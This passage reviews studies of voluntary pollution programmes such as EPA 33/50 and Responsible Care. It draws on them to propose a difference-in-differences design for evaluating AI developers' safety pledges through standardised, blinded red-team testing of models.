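Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participation significantly reduced chemical firms' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. They corrected for firms choosing whether to join. The usual method is to estimate each firm's probability of joining from traits such as its size and past pollution, then use that probability to estimate the effect on releases. They also found that participation lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. A firm that had merely relabelled cuts it had already made would probably not have seen its returns fall.

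The estimated effect of 33/50 was large for a voluntary environmental programme. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* compares seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, with effects ranging from zero to 28%. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10%, far smaller than that of 33/50.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007) came to the opposite conclusion in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*. They studied 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. (This is Neha Khanna; the 1999 study was by Madhu Khanna.)

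According to Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, the 1999 result disappears in the later study because that study accounts for the cuts firms had made before the programme and for time effects, which are separate terms for each year that absorb changes common to all firms. Suppose every firm cuts its releases by 10% a year, whether or not it signs the pledge, and many sign in 1991. Their releases are lower after signing than before, so a model without year terms may count the general decline as an effect of the pledge. Earlier cuts matter because a firm that began replacing a solvent in 1989 may still be converting its plants in 1993.

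Bi and Khanna report that Innes and Sam (2008) allowed for time and industry effects across a broad range of manufacturers and still found that participation reduced releases, so the 2007 study did not settle the matter.

Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a participant. The EPA counted a whole company even if only one of its plants was involved. Bi and Khanna found that participating companies owned 5,832 plants in their data, but only 1,033 of those plants had made a commitment. Across 12,463 plants, they estimated that participating plants made yearly cuts at a rate 35% higher than other plants did. If other plants cut by 10% a year, for example, participating plants would cut by 13.5%. Plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did not do significantly better than non-participants. In the published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's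 voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), they again found faster cuts by participants, but the effect was weaker when they counted participation by company instead of by plant.

However, a study of plant data reached the opposite conclusion. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) looked at 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. The 126 plants that made their own commitments cut releases by 46.3% from 1991 to 1995, the rest cut them by 42.8%, and Vidovic and Khanna found no effect of commitment in their statistical model. But if head office had told every plant to cut pollution because the company had signed, this comparison would miss the effect of signing.

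The result also depends on which companies are compared. In the same paper, 197 publicly traded participants cut releases by 42.4%, slightly less than the 43.6% for 171 publicly traded companies that did not join. Among all companies with data, publicly traded or not, participants cut releases by 41.8% and non-participants by 30.4%. The programme probably caused some extra reductions, mostly among early joiners, but much smaller ones than the EPA's totals suggest.

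### Responsible Care and the missing iron fist

The chemical industry had started its own programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company should cut. Members assessed themselves each year and sent the results to the association. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

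*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

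Members started out dirtier than similar non-members and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main model but not in a stricter one that compared each firm with itself. The stricter estimate was based only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

A comparison with the years before the programme gives firmer evidence. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The difference remained significant in the stricter model. The study found no evidence that joining made firms improve faster.

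King and Lenox argue that a pledge without sanctions attracts heavy polluters. If outsiders can't easily tell members apart, these firms can join and share the group's good name while doing little. After an accident, they can also point to their membership as evidence that they took care. Economists call this adverse selection because the pledge appeals most to the firms that least deserve the credit.

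This explains why members were dirtier, but perhaps not why most of them had joined. The association was founded in 1872 and imposed the programme on its existing members, so many of the 130 firms had presumably joined before there was a pledge to hide behind. Shirking fits these firms better, because they could adopt the codes on paper without changing much in their plants. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members and made them improve faster. If so, Responsible Care did some good that would make it look worse when the two groups are compared.

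Weak targets may be another reason such programmes disappoint. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes Darnall and Sides's review of nine earlier studies. Darnall suggested that non-participants may set themselves stronger goals than the programmes set for participants.

By 2002 the industry had tightened Responsible Care, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that partly credits his research with Lenox for improving Responsible Care.

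### A threat recruits more firms than it reforms

The EPA said a company would receive "no special scrutiny if it elects not to participate" in 33/50 (quoted in Innes and Sam), and no relief from enforcement if it joined. In the compliance inequality, p0 and p1 were therefore supposed to be equal. Some companies may not have believed this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) cites studies in which previously inspected firms were more likely to join and more likely to cut releases.

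Other governments used stronger incentives. Denmark refunded most of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed efficiency agreements, and a firm that broke its agreement had to repay the refund in full. Studies estimated the resulting savings at 2% to 8%. Across the energy programmes that Resources compares, those with the strongest incentives did best, but typical effects were still only about 5%. Incentives had a much larger effect on participation, which was nearly universal in some programmes. High participation matters because a 5% cut by every firm in an industry reduces pollution five times as much as a 5% cut by firms responsible for a fifth of the industry's pollution.

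Griffiths and colleagues describe research on another EPA programme, Strategic Goals, in which the threat of regulation helped explain pollution reductions by both participants and non-participants.

Griffiths and colleagues studied a state programme in Ohio. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to set five-year reduction targets, and 44 accepted. The study matched plants with similar ones and compared their emissions before and after. Air emissions fell significantly after plants were invited, whether or not they joined. Perhaps the invitation made managers realise that the state was watching them. But plants chosen for high emissions in one year often emit less later simply because that year was unusually bad, so the estimate may overstate the invitation's effect.

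### What carries over to AI

AI pledges raise some of the same problems. Three developers had published safety frameworks before they promised to do so in Seoul, much as 33/50 participants counted cuts made before 1991. Safety frameworks also resemble the Responsible Care codes because they describe procedures and let each company decide how much risk to accept.

Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, distinguishes three increasingly difficult questions: whether conduct changed after a starting date, whether it changed more than it would have without the programme, and whether regulation would have done better. Most research on AI pledges has not answered even the first. Voluntary agreements often lack the necessary data. Harrison cites a 1997 European review in which 118 of 137 agreements did not require companies to report their results.

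There are also far fewer AI developers than chemical plants. Among xAI and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, only xAI did not sign the White House commitments. If the pledge had no effect, xAI would still have a one-in-seven chance of improving least of the seven, so even that result would be weak evidence that the pledge worked. xAI also had no public model before the July 2023 signing, so there is no baseline for its later models.

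AI models also change much faster than chemicals do. A pound of toluene was the same in 1988 and 1995, but a model released two years after another can do things the first could not. A newer model might refuse dangerous requests more often and still be more dangerous, because the answers it does give are more useful.

### A study of AI pledges that would meet the same standard

Researchers can still test an old AI model if they have a copy, whereas the economists who studied pollution could not go back and measure a factory's emissions in 1985. Researchers could therefore build the missing baseline now, at least for models with published weights and for closed models that developers have kept and will let outsiders examine.

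| Pollution studies | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Pounds of toxic chemicals released | How often testers get dangerous help from a model, and how useful that help is |
| Reports required from every large plant | The same tests on every developer's models, whether or not it signed |
| Releases before the programme | Tests of at least two models per developer from before the pledge |
| Individual plants | Individual models |
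| Adjustment for plant size and industry | Adjustment for capability and for whether the weights are public |

Testers would need to spend equal effort attacking each model instead of reusing one list of attacks, because developers block attacks they know about. The testers should also not know which developers had signed.

Suppose testers get dangerous help from signatories' models in 60% of attempts before a pledge and 30% afterwards, while the rate for other developers falls from 70% to 55%. Signatories improved by 30 points and the others by 15, so the first estimate of the pledge's effect is 15 points. Researchers would then check how much each group was improving across the two generations of models before the pledge. If signatories were already improving by 15 points more per generation than the others, the estimate falls to zero. The figures for 33/50 show why this check is essential.

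The September 2026 accord would be better to study than the 2023 commitments because Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. Adding Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek would give five developers to compare with the six signatories, although the Chinese companies face different laws and one signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Researchers should record what each company already does before the first deadline on 31 December, including whether it has an external auditor. They should also publish their method in advance so they can't choose the comparison that gives the most striking result.

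Such a study would depend on companies' cooperation unless a law required them to supply the data. California's SB 53 could provide that data for AI, as the Toxics Release Inventory did for pollution, if legislators amended it to require the same safety measurements for every large model.

Governments could produce stronger evidence by choosing at random whom to invite first. If officials planned to ask 40 smaller developers to sign a pledge, they could invite a random 20 this year and the rest next year, then compare all 20 invited developers, including any that refused, with the 20 still waiting. Willing firms signing first would then not skew the comparison, which would also capture any effect of the invitation itself, as in Ohio. This method would reveal less about the largest developers, such as OpenAI and Google, because there are too few of them to divide into groups and they would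 hear about the pledge anyway.
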